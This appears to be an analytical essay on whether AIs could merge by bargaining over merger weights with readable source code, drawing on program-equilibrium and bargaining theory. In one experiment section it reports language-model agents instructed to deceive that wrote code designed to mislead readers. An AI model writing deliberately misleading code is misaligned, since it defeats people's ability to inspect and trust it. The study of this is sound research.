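| A submits the 3/5–2/5 program | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.44 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. A prefers the 3/5–2/5 program and B prefers the equal-weights one, but each would rather accept the other's favourite than fight. The agents could add a row and a column for every other pair of weights, and each matching pair would be stable too. (What happens when agents commit to incompatible programs at the same time is the subject of a later section.)

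Higher security levels would narrow the range. If A and B could each guarantee themselves 0.25, only points on the curve with x between 0.25 and about 0.87 would be enforceable, corresponding to weights for A between 1/3 and about 0.63. Within that range, neither agent would find anything in the other's code that makes one pair of weights more stable than another.

Visible code can create a bargaining problem where none existed. In fight-or-relinquish without commitments, each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does. Both fight and get 2 each, and they have nothing to negotiate because neither could trust a promise to relinquish. Once their programs can read each other, the players can share 10 units instead of 4, and they have to decide who gets the additional 6.

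According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), full transparency "can make the problem of equilibrium selection very difficult". Barasz and colleagues list equilibrium selection among their open problems, observing that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but give no insight into how to resolve it. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that earlier work on program games concentrated on which equilibria exist and didn't study how players might fail to coordinate on one.

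Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but fairly likely if the two can talk first. That seems right for a house sale, and AIs could talk too. But if the buyer and the seller prefer different contracts, they are bargaining when they discuss which one to sign. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) are less optimistic. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, they point out that even players who can make credible joint commitments may be unable to agree on any particular payoffs if they disagree about what would happen by default.

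A programmer can build the choice of bargain into the code. *Freaky Fairness*, an online post, proposes a program that treats exact copies of itself as friends. If every player has submitted a copy, the programs calculate what each possible group of players could guarantee itself, then divide the gains by the Shapley value, a formula that gives players shares based on their average contribution to such groups. In fight-or-relinquish, each player would get its security level of 2 plus half of the additional 6, for a total of 5. A reply, *Freaky unfairness*, disputes the post's claim that the arrangement is stable even if groups of players switch programs together. Even with two agents, the program uses the Shapley value only because its programmer chose it, and a program with a different rule would be equally stable as long as the rule gave each player at least its security level. A commenter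 on the original post noted that programs with access to each other's code can carry out "any mutually-agreed rule".

### Symmetric agents and copies

A defender of premise 3 might say that similar agents don't need anyone to choose a rule for them, because agents that reason in the same way about the same situation will reach the same conclusion. In fight-or-relinquish, neither A nor B has a reason to expect more than the other, so both should settle on (5, 5).

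*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) makes this argument precise. It considers symmetric games, in which swapping the players' positions changes nothing, and assumes that each player treats its own change of strategy as evidence that the other will make the same change. If the players are exact copies, each is certain that the other will. A shared strategy is then an equilibrium only if no other shared strategy would give them more. Applied to the choice of programs in fight-or-relinquish, this condition selects a program that gives each player 5, because a program that treats the players alike can't give either of them more than half of 10.

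This reasoning is controversial, since causal decision theorists hold that an agent should ignore such correlations unless its choice causes the other's. Kundu and colleagues also tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling them how similar they were to the other player and sampling each decision ten times. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. So even agents that know they are copies may not reason as the symmetry argument requires. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case for the argument, because mutual cooperation is the obvious deal and the players don't have to divide anything.

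Identical programs don't guarantee equal payoffs. Tennenholtz's general program can check whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2 and behave differently in each role. In fight-or-relinquish, both players could submit the same program, containing the 80–20 lottery in player 1's favour. Neither player would gain by switching, but player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 2. The symmetry argument works only if the agents choose their programs without giving weight to which of them is called player 1.

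*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that similarity leads to equal payoffs under fairly strict conditions. Each player's program receives only a measure of how different the two programs are. If the game is symmetric and additive, and the measure is sensible (for instance, copies must count as least different), the Pareto-optimal equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. A game is additive if each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is additive, because cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Fight-or-relinquish is not, because fighting is worth 10 against a player who relinquishes and only 2 against one who fights. With a less natural measure of difference, unequal outcomes can be equilibria even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as one where one player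 always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

Merging agents would rarely be symmetric in the required sense. Two exact copies that both want the universe full of paperclips have no conflict to settle. Copies can have conflicting goals if each cares about itself or its own user, but Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare in practice, since two language-model agents would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions. The agents in Dai's proposal have different goals, so at best they share a method of reasoning.

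Their opportunities would also have to be symmetric, and in the running example they aren't. Starting from B's best outcome, A's first small gains barely reduce B's payoff, whereas starting from A's best outcome, B's first small gains each reduce A's payoff by about half as much as B gains, with each agent's payoff measured in its own units. No change of units makes these two ends of the curve alike, so the curve has no symmetric point for the agents to find.

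They could aim for equal payoffs anyway, which would give each about 0.62 and spend 38% of the resources on A's goal. But equal payoffs, like equal weights, depend on arbitrary units. Doubling the numbers in A's utility function would cut that share to 17%. Agents with a shared method of reasoning might still converge if that method included a rule for unequal cases like this one. They would then agree because they shared that rule, and agents that shared a different rule could agree on other weights.

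## What agents learn by reading each other's code

According to premises 1 and 2, A and B can read each other's goals, beliefs and resources, so both know the feasible set and the disagreement point. To the extent this is true, transparency removes one of the main reasons bargaining fails. Negotiators often lose deals that would benefit both sides because each hides how little it would accept.

### Deals lost to private information

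Suppose a seller and a buyer are negotiating over a used car. The least the seller would accept (its reservation price) and the most the buyer would pay could each be anything from 0 to 100. Each side knows only its own figure and considers every figure within that range equally likely for the other. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

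Under this rule, revealing your true reservation price isn't the best strategy. A seller who asks for slightly more than its reservation price gets more money if the sale goes through, and runs only a small risk of losing a sale that was barely worth making. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with a reservation price of 40 asks for about 52, and a buyer who would pay up to 60 offers about 48. The sale falls through, even though both would gain from trading at 50. Trade happens only when the car is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Only about 28% of all pairs trade, although half could benefit from it.

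Changing the rule can't fully solve this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both sides take part voluntarily, receive no subsidy, and can lie about their figures, no rule secures every mutually beneficial sale in cases like this one. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) as a conflict between efficiency and incentive compatibility, the requirement that nobody gains by misreporting what they know. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with humans less often than a model that imitated human negotiators.

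If the seller and buyer could read each other's figures, neither could bluff. They would know that any price between 40 and 60 benefits them both. They wouldn't lose the sale by misjudging each other, but they would still have to choose a price in that range.

The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in 1995. Because war is costly, there is usually a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, summarises Fearon's two main explanations of why rational states fight anyway. They have private information about their capabilities and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a settlement. The previous section dealt with commitment. Reading code should help most with the problem of private information.

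### How verified strength can prevent a war

Suppose again that a war between A and B would destroy a fifth of the universe, and that each agent values a share of the universe in proportion to the share's size. B is either weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance, so war is worth 32% of the universe to a weak B and 56% to a strong one. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. A makes one final offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as war.

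| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | B accepts, A keeps 68% | B fights, A expects 24% | 59.2% |
| 56% | B accepts, A keeps 44% | B accepts, A keeps 44% | 44% |
| 32% or 56%, after reading B's code | B accepts 32%, A keeps 68% | B accepts 56%, A keeps 44% | 63.2% |

Without access to B's code, A does best by offering 32%, even though this leads to war whenever B is strong. B could announce that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same, because being believed would raise its share from 32% to 56%, so A has no reason to believe the announcement. If A can verify B's strength by reading its code, A offers 56% to a strong B and 32% to a weak one, and there is no war.

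A gets all of the benefit, but only because A makes the final offer. If B made the final offer, B would get the 20% of the universe that peace saves, for a total of 52% if B is weak and 76% if B is strong.

Transparency can also make one side worse off. Suppose A had thought there was only a 40% chance that B was weak. A would have offered 56% to be safe. A weak B would then rather keep its code closed, because A would offer 24 percentage points less after reading it.

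But secrecy may not help a weak B for long. If a strong B expects to receive even a small part of what peace saves, it will reveal its code to avoid being mistaken for a weak one. A can then infer that any B that refuses is weak. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that agents will often disclose private information simply because they can prove it.

In a 2019 online discussion of Dai's claim that AIs could coordinate easily, one participant suggested why bargaining might be easier for AIs than for humans. The participant reasoned that war only happens when the two sides lack common knowledge about who would win, since otherwise they would agree to avoid the losses of fighting. AIs that are better at establishing this knowledge should therefore have fewer wars.

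Another participant objected that this assumes enforceable agreements. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would win a war with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could settle the outcome by rolling a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could invade anyway, which would raise the weaker country's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. The weaker country could instead surrender in exchange for compensation, but the stronger one could then seize the compensation along with everything else.

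This objection is weaker against merging AIs than against countries, because the loser has nothing left to fight with once both parents have transferred their resources to the successor. Still, the original claim is too strong. A third participant noted that the two sides would also need common knowledge of what they would lose in a war. Even that might not be enough, since the players in the scheduling example knew all the payoffs and still failed to meet.

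### Conditional disclosure

An agent that opens its code can expose more than its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 could launch a sneak attack on one of them, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't attack while both places are equally likely.

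Inspectors who came to assess country 2's army would also find its weak point. A strong country 2 therefore refuses to admit them, even though they would confirm its strength, and unravelling fails. If country 1 thinks a strong army sufficiently unlikely, it makes a low offer and the two go to war. AIs could easily face the same problem, since the code that shows how strong an agent is may also show how to hack it.

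DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a program that checks whether the other player's program will disclose its player's information and carry out its part of a particular plan. If so, the first program does the same. Otherwise it keeps its player's information secret and punishes the other player. In the war example, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 had bound itself not to use their findings for a sneak attack.

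Punishment includes keeping the punisher's private information secret, because a player who knew it might be able to exploit it. In an earlier model by Peters and Szentes, the programs disclosed information unconditionally, which left the punishing player exposed and supported fewer outcomes. In another, by Forges, players couldn't verify each other's information, so an outcome could be stable only if nobody gained by lying. That requirement causes the inefficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Conditional disclosure removes it, because a program can require the other player's true information before it cooperates.

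The resulting theorem extends the commitment folk theorem to players with private information. An outcome is an equilibrium if it is feasible and each player, given what it privately knows, expects a payoff at least as high as it could guarantee itself while being punished. Players can therefore reach efficient deals that private information would otherwise block.

Many divisions also remain possible. In the example with A and B, if war is the worst that either can do to the other, they could sustain a plan that gives B 32% when weak and 56% when strong, one that gives B 52% and 76%, or anything in between. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that when several efficient outcomes are arguably fair, agents will need to coordinate on one or be flexible about which they accept.

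The paper also describes a program that implements the scheme by running the other player's program to see what it will do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking further. The programs share a source of random numbers so that copies do this together. This shortcut makes them slightly exploitable, but a player who switches to another program can gain at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

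An agent that shows its program may give away its secrets before any condition on disclosing them can take effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately from the code that governs strategy. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the agents' programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

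### What the code leaves out

Even agents that fully reveal their code to each other may not learn the disagreement point. An agent's code shows how it responds to information, and its memory shows what it believes, but both can omit facts about the outside world. For example, if B's developers have reserve computing power that they never told B about, A won't discover it by reading B's code and memory.

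The agents' estimates of who would win a war depend on facts like these. Suppose A's evidence suggests A has a 70% chance of winning, while B's evidence suggests B has a 60% chance. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, A expects 56% of the universe from fighting and B expects 48%. These add up to 104%, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Reading each other's code might bring their estimates closer. But if they interpret the same evidence differently, each may know exactly what the other believes and still think the other is wrong. In that case, premise 2 fails even though premise 1 holds.

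A may also be unable to work out what B's code will do. Duclaux and colleagues show one obstacle with a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that it will defect against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. So if the proof system proves only true statements, the search must fail and the program defects. The statement is therefore true but has no proof within the length limit. A proof that a search will fail can be longer than any proof the search considers.

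A limit on proof length can prevent cooperation between programs that would both benefit from it. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose a FairBot with such a limit meets a program that cooperates with everyone except one named opponent. That program searches for a proof that it is facing the named opponent and cooperates if it finds none. It will cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot can confirm this only by proving that the search will find nothing. Whether that proof fits within FairBot's limit depends on an open problem in logic. If it doesn't fit, FairBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

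Language models can often, but not always, predict what short programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs written by people for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also replaced the other names in the code with random strings. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs averaged only 76 lines, and the code of an AI capable of merging would be far longer.

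Much of that code might be a neural network, which needn't contain a readable utility function. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that commitments, too, may be implicit in a network's parameters, and that agents trained by different developers may be unable to recognise each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

A participant in the 2019 discussion raised the same doubt about goals. Dai replied that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, without writing the functions out, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai also expected that AIs whose goals are easy to isolate would outcompete the others, because they could merge.

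But Dai conceded that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to determine the weights. Utilities have no natural units, so to choose sensible weights, the parents need to know which outcomes each network scores highly, how high the scores can go, and what each parent would score without a merger. A successor can add two scores without anyone understanding what produces them, so agreeing on the weights may take more transparency than building the successor.

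### Experiments with programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents, all using the language model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs could read each other during play. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

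The agents played the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins in two colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

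After the first stage, most of the agents' strategies responded to the opponent's previous program, and a judge model classified only 9.9% as independent of it. However, the programs themselves used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs similar to Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

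Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader, though they didn't do much better than their opponents. Visible code may therefore still mislead a reader with limited ability. The researchers also used the average scores to simulate populations in which successful types of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their scores took over.

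Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They used eight programs and a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. A program cooperates if these probabilities make it likely enough that its opponent is one it would choose to cooperate with.

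With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Each player got 2 in the first, 1.5 in the second and 0 in the third. The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs with above-average payoffs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as partial transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and received information about how their opponents behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency level of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that required 50% confidence, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every transparency level. These thresholds assume that the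 doubtful proofs described above don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but not at a single threshold.

The content of the information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, program equilibria in which neither player randomises produce only outcomes that were already stable without transparency. An agent gains no credibility by publishing millions of lines of code if it can still secretly change its behaviour.

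The experiments give some support to the idea that transparency helps agents choose an equilibrium as well as enforce one, since Duclaux and colleagues' populations reliably moved away from mutual defection. But that choice was between payoffs of 2 each and 0 each, and every player prefers 2. Neither experiment tested an unequal division. All three games are symmetric, and none of Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs holds out for a larger share than its opponent's. A test closer to a merger would use a game such as fight-or-relinquish, where the players rank the efficient outcomes differently, and would include programs that insist on different outcomes.

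## Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and the choice of a division rule

Suppose A and B have learned everything relevant to the merger from each other's code. They agree that the feasible set is everything on or below the curve y = 1 − x², and that both will get 0 if they reach no deal. According to premise 3, a problem as fully known as this one has a single rational division. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a division, and the two best known lead to different merger weights.

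The Nash solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs, (x − d_A)(y − d_B), where x and y are the agents' payoffs from the deal and d_A and d_B are their disagreement payoffs. Here the product is x(1 − x²), which is largest when x is 1/√3, or about 0.577.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Their solution is the efficient outcome at which both agents get the same fraction of the most they could gain:

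(x − d_A)/(m_A − d_A) = (y − d_B)/(m_B − d_B),

where m_A and m_B are the highest payoffs the agents could get without pushing each other below the disagreement point. Here both maximums are 1, so the agents get equal payoffs of about 0.618.

| Rule | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | A's weight | B's weight | Resources spent on A's goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 33% |
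| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.553 | 0.447 | 38% |

A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B does better under the Nash solution. If each demands its payoff under the rule it prefers, A asks for 0.618 and B for 0.667. A successor would need 38% of the resources to satisfy A and 67% to satisfy B, or about 105% in all. Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two rules to illustrate how agents can disagree about fairness even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

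### Independence and monotonicity

Premise 3 would still hold if rationality required agents to reject every rule but one. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch lists three conditions that both rules satisfy.

1. Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for both agents.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the agents' payoffs leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same payoff.
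3. Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of an agent's utility function doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.

Both rules are scale invariant, so they avoid the problem with equal weights, where rescaling one agent's utility function can change the division. If A's programmers double every number in its utility function, the Nash weights change from 0.536 and 0.464 to 0.366 and 0.634, but the successor still spends a third of the resources on A's goal.

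Nash added independence of irrelevant alternatives to these conditions. If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it must remain the solution. Nash argued that if two rational people would agree on an outcome with every option open, they should be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance, and that doing so only reduces the larger problem to the smaller one.

Nash's proof depends heavily on independence, which lets him treat A and B's asymmetric problem as part of a symmetric one. Dividing A's payoffs by 0.577 and B's by 0.667 puts the Nash solution at (1, 1). In these units, the tangent to the frontier at that point is the line where the payoffs add up to 2. The frontier never rises above this line, so no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. Now consider a larger problem in which every pair adding up to 2 or less is feasible. This problem is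 symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1). The real problem is the larger one with some options removed, but (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it is also the solution to the real problem.

Suppose A's goal can use at most half of the resources, so that A can't get more than 0.707. The Nash solution stays the same, because it spends only a third of the resources on A's goal. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on A's largest possible gain, which has fallen, so it moves from 0.618 each to 0.518 for A and 0.732 for B. Whether the lost options should matter is open to argument. A can object that neither solution had chosen any of them. B can reply that the Nash solution now gives A 82% of its maximum and B only 67%. The agents' preferences have also reversed, so that A now prefers the Nash solution and B prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

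Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. If A's maximum stays the same, and B's best possible payoff doesn't fall at any level of A's payoff, then B must not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the agents can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and any lottery over these and the disagreement point. Both rules select (0.75, 0.75). An invention then makes (1, 0.7) feasible too, which raises B's best possible payoff at every level of A's payoff above 0. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives each agent 0.769. The Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers B's payoff, so under the Nash rule B would have a reason to keep such an invention secret.

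Rachmilevitch explains that only the Nash solution satisfies the three shared conditions plus independence, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies the three plus monotonicity. No rule therefore satisfies all five. The egalitarian solution, which gives both agents equal gains, satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. It happens to match the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the running example, but using it requires a common scale for the agents' utilities, which they lack.

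Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, remark that no axiom is universally accepted. Theorists keep finding new arguments for both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, considered rules that give each player at least the smaller of two payoffs, the one it would get if both players gained equally and the one it would get if both fell equally far short of their best outcomes. For two players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that does so. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) introduces a different axiom, which only the Nash solution satisfies among scale-invariant rules.

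In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) rejects the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions because neither always chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. Peitler's axioms lead to relative utilitarianism, the rule based on a 0–1 scale that Karni and Weymark defend. In the running example this rule gives equal weights, which B would prefer to the result of either other rule. Peitler's objection concerns how a rule behaves across different problems, but A and B face only one. Once they have chosen their weights by any of these rules, the successor maximises expected utility.

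The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also depend on the agents' attitudes to risk. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two agents choose a point between 0 and 1. The first wants 0, the second wants 1, and each loses 1 if they fail to agree. If each agent's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred point, both rules select 1/2. If the first agent's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, it still ranks the points in the same order, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. An AI that learned its goals from comparisons between outcomes might have a definite ranking of outcomes but no definite attitude to gambles. In that case, neither rule would select a definite point, even if the AI's source code were fully readable.

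### Alternating offers

Another way to defend premise 3 is to model the negotiation as a game, without using axioms, and work out how rational agents would play it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did this in 1982. In his game, one agent makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer. This continues until someone accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

The agents need a reason not to haggle forever. Suppose that after each refusal there is a probability p that the talks break down for good and both agents get 0. If B refuses an offer, it can expect 1 − p times what it would get from its own counter-offer. B accepts anything at least that good, so A offers exactly that much. B calculates its offer to A in the same way. Only one pair of offers on the curve satisfies both conditions. The table shows these offers, with A's payoff first. In each case the other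 agent accepts immediately.

| Chance of breakdown after a refusal | Outcome if A makes the first offer | Outcome if B makes the first offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.756, 0.429 | 0.378, 0.857 |
| 10% | 0.607, 0.631 | 0.547, 0.701 |
| 1% | 0.580, 0.663 | 0.574, 0.670 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.577, 0.667 |

As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and both outcomes approach the Nash solution. In every row, A's offer and B's offer have the same product of payoffs, because each agent's payoff under the other's offer is 1 − p times its payoff under its own. The two offers therefore lie on opposite sides of the Nash solution, where the product is largest, and converge on it as p approaches zero. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established the same connection for two pressures to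 agree, the risk of breakdown and the agents' impatience.

This is a better argument for the Nash solution than the axioms provide. It doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, and machines could exchange offers so quickly that they would lose almost nothing by going another round. If all merging agents bargained this way, anyone who knew the bargaining problem could predict the weights.

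### What the result depends on

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) show in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that when impatience drives the agreement, the outcome approaches an asymmetric version of the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. This version favours the more patient agent, the one with the lower discount rate (the rate at which it marks down later payoffs). In the running example, if A's rate is half of B's, A gets 0.707 and half of the resources go to its goal. If A's rate is twice B's, A gets 0.447 and a fifth of the resources. Making offers faster doesn't remove this effect, because the outcome depends on the ratio of the two rates. Agents that read each other's code could learn both rates, but the less patient one would have reason to object to a procedure that rewards patience.

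The outcome also depends on the form of the cost of delay. Suppose the agents are splitting a dollar and each loses a fixed sum per round instead of a fraction of its payoff. If the agent with the lower cost makes the first offer, it gets the whole dollar. If the costs are equal and no more than a third of a dollar, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents refuse offers and waste money before they settle. Binmore and colleagues use this case to question whether rational players with complete information must reach an efficient outcome.

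Rubinstein's result can also fail if the agents can't divide the gains finely enough. If they can split the dollar only into whole cents, and a round's delay reduces the value of each agent's payoff by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this exception would be unimportant because people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in delay. That may not hold for machines that exchange offers in microseconds. With three players taking turns, every division can be an equilibrium if a round's delay reduces the value of each player's payoff by no more than half, so the result is little help to a whole society of AIs that wants to merge at once.

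Other protocols lead to other rules. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe a negotiation with four stages:

1. Both agents state a claim.
2. Each names a probability with which it will let the talks fail if the other insists on its claim.
3. The agent that named the lower probability proposes a compromise.
4. The other agent accepts the compromise or insists on its claim and takes the risk.

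The equilibrium is the Nash solution if the agents can't revise their claims in the third stage, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. In the running example with free revision, each agent claims the maximum of 1 and names a probability of 0.382. An agent that insists can then expect 0.618, so the proposer has to offer it that much. If A named 0.3 instead, it would make the proposal but would have to offer B 0.7 and would keep only 0.548. If A named 0.5, B would make the proposal and A would still get 0.618.

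A would therefore want the agents to be able to revise their claims during the talks, and B would not. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn also find that adding ultimatums to alternating offers moves the outcome away from the Nash solution and towards the Kalai-Smorodinsky one. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm if people can break it at a cost. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the technological assumptions.

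Transparency itself creates a deeper difficulty. In Rubinstein's game an agent can't bind itself to a demand. Binmore and colleagues explain that if one player could commit to holding out for some share, the other could do no better than settle for the rest, and any division could result. They set this aside because they doubt that people can make such commitments, but they add that take-it-or-leave-it demands would be overwhelmingly important wherever they are realistic. A program that refuses any offer below 0.7 makes such a demand, and source-code transparency lets the other side verify it. This defence of premise 3 therefore assumes that agents can't make the binding commitments that premise 4 relies on.

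In 1953, Nash analyzed a game in which two players make binding demands at the same time. They get what they demanded if the two demands are jointly feasible, and their disagreement payoffs otherwise. Every efficient division is an equilibrium, just as every pair of weights was in the program game. Nash then supposed that the players are slightly unsure where the frontier of feasible payoffs lies. A player who demands 1% more gets 1% more if the deal goes through, but is more likely to make the demands incompatible. As the uncertainty shrinks, all equilibria in which the players have some chance of agreeing approach the Nash solution.

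This result still holds when agents can commit, and real agents would probably not know exactly what their successor could achieve. But it assumes that both agents have the same uncertainty about this and make their demands without seeing each other's. If they knew the frontier exactly, as premise 2 requires, the argument wouldn't apply. So more transparency would give the agents less reason to settle on the Nash solution.

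### Bargaining over the rule

Agents that favour different rules could try to settle that disagreement by a further procedure, such as the one van Damme (1986) analysed in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each player names a rule and demands its payoff under that rule. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded, then apply their rules again to the remaining outcomes.

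In the running example, A starts by demanding 0.618 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B demands 0.667 under the Nash rule. After the first round of discarding, the Nash solution is still available, so by independence B's demand stays at 0.667. But A's maximum has fallen from 1 to 0.618, a bigger drop than B's, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives A only 0.597. A's demand then falls to 0.587, 0.582 and on towards 0.577, the payoff A would have got by naming the Nash rule at the start. Van Damme considered efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rules that also meet a condition on attitudes to risk, and proved that the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, obtained a similar result for any number of players without restricting the rules.

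These results do not rescue premise 3, because economists have found other reasonable procedures that favour different rules. Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution became the only optimal rule to name, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) fixes some of the defects in Chun's version and reaches the same conclusion. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* presents another modification, which favours the egalitarian solution. A and B could foresee which rule each procedure favours, so they would disagree about the procedure for the same reason that they disagreed about the rule.

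A procedure could instead compromise between the two rules. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, suggest improving the disagreement point step by step until it reaches the frontier. Both agents' rules give A at least 0.577 and B at least 0.618. If the agents treat this pair as a new disagreement point and apply the two rules to the remaining gains, both rules select almost exactly the same outcome, with 0.598 for A and 0.643 for B. The agents would lose almost nothing by using this procedure, and it would be sensible for designers to build it in. But B would still do better under van Damme's procedure and A under Chun's, so agents without a shared procedure would have to bargain over this one as well.

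### Focal points

People often coordinate without any theory of rationality, by choosing an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such options, now known as focal points. Two people splitting a dollar will probably both think of 50–50 and expect each other to think of it. Perhaps AIs could settle their weights the same way.

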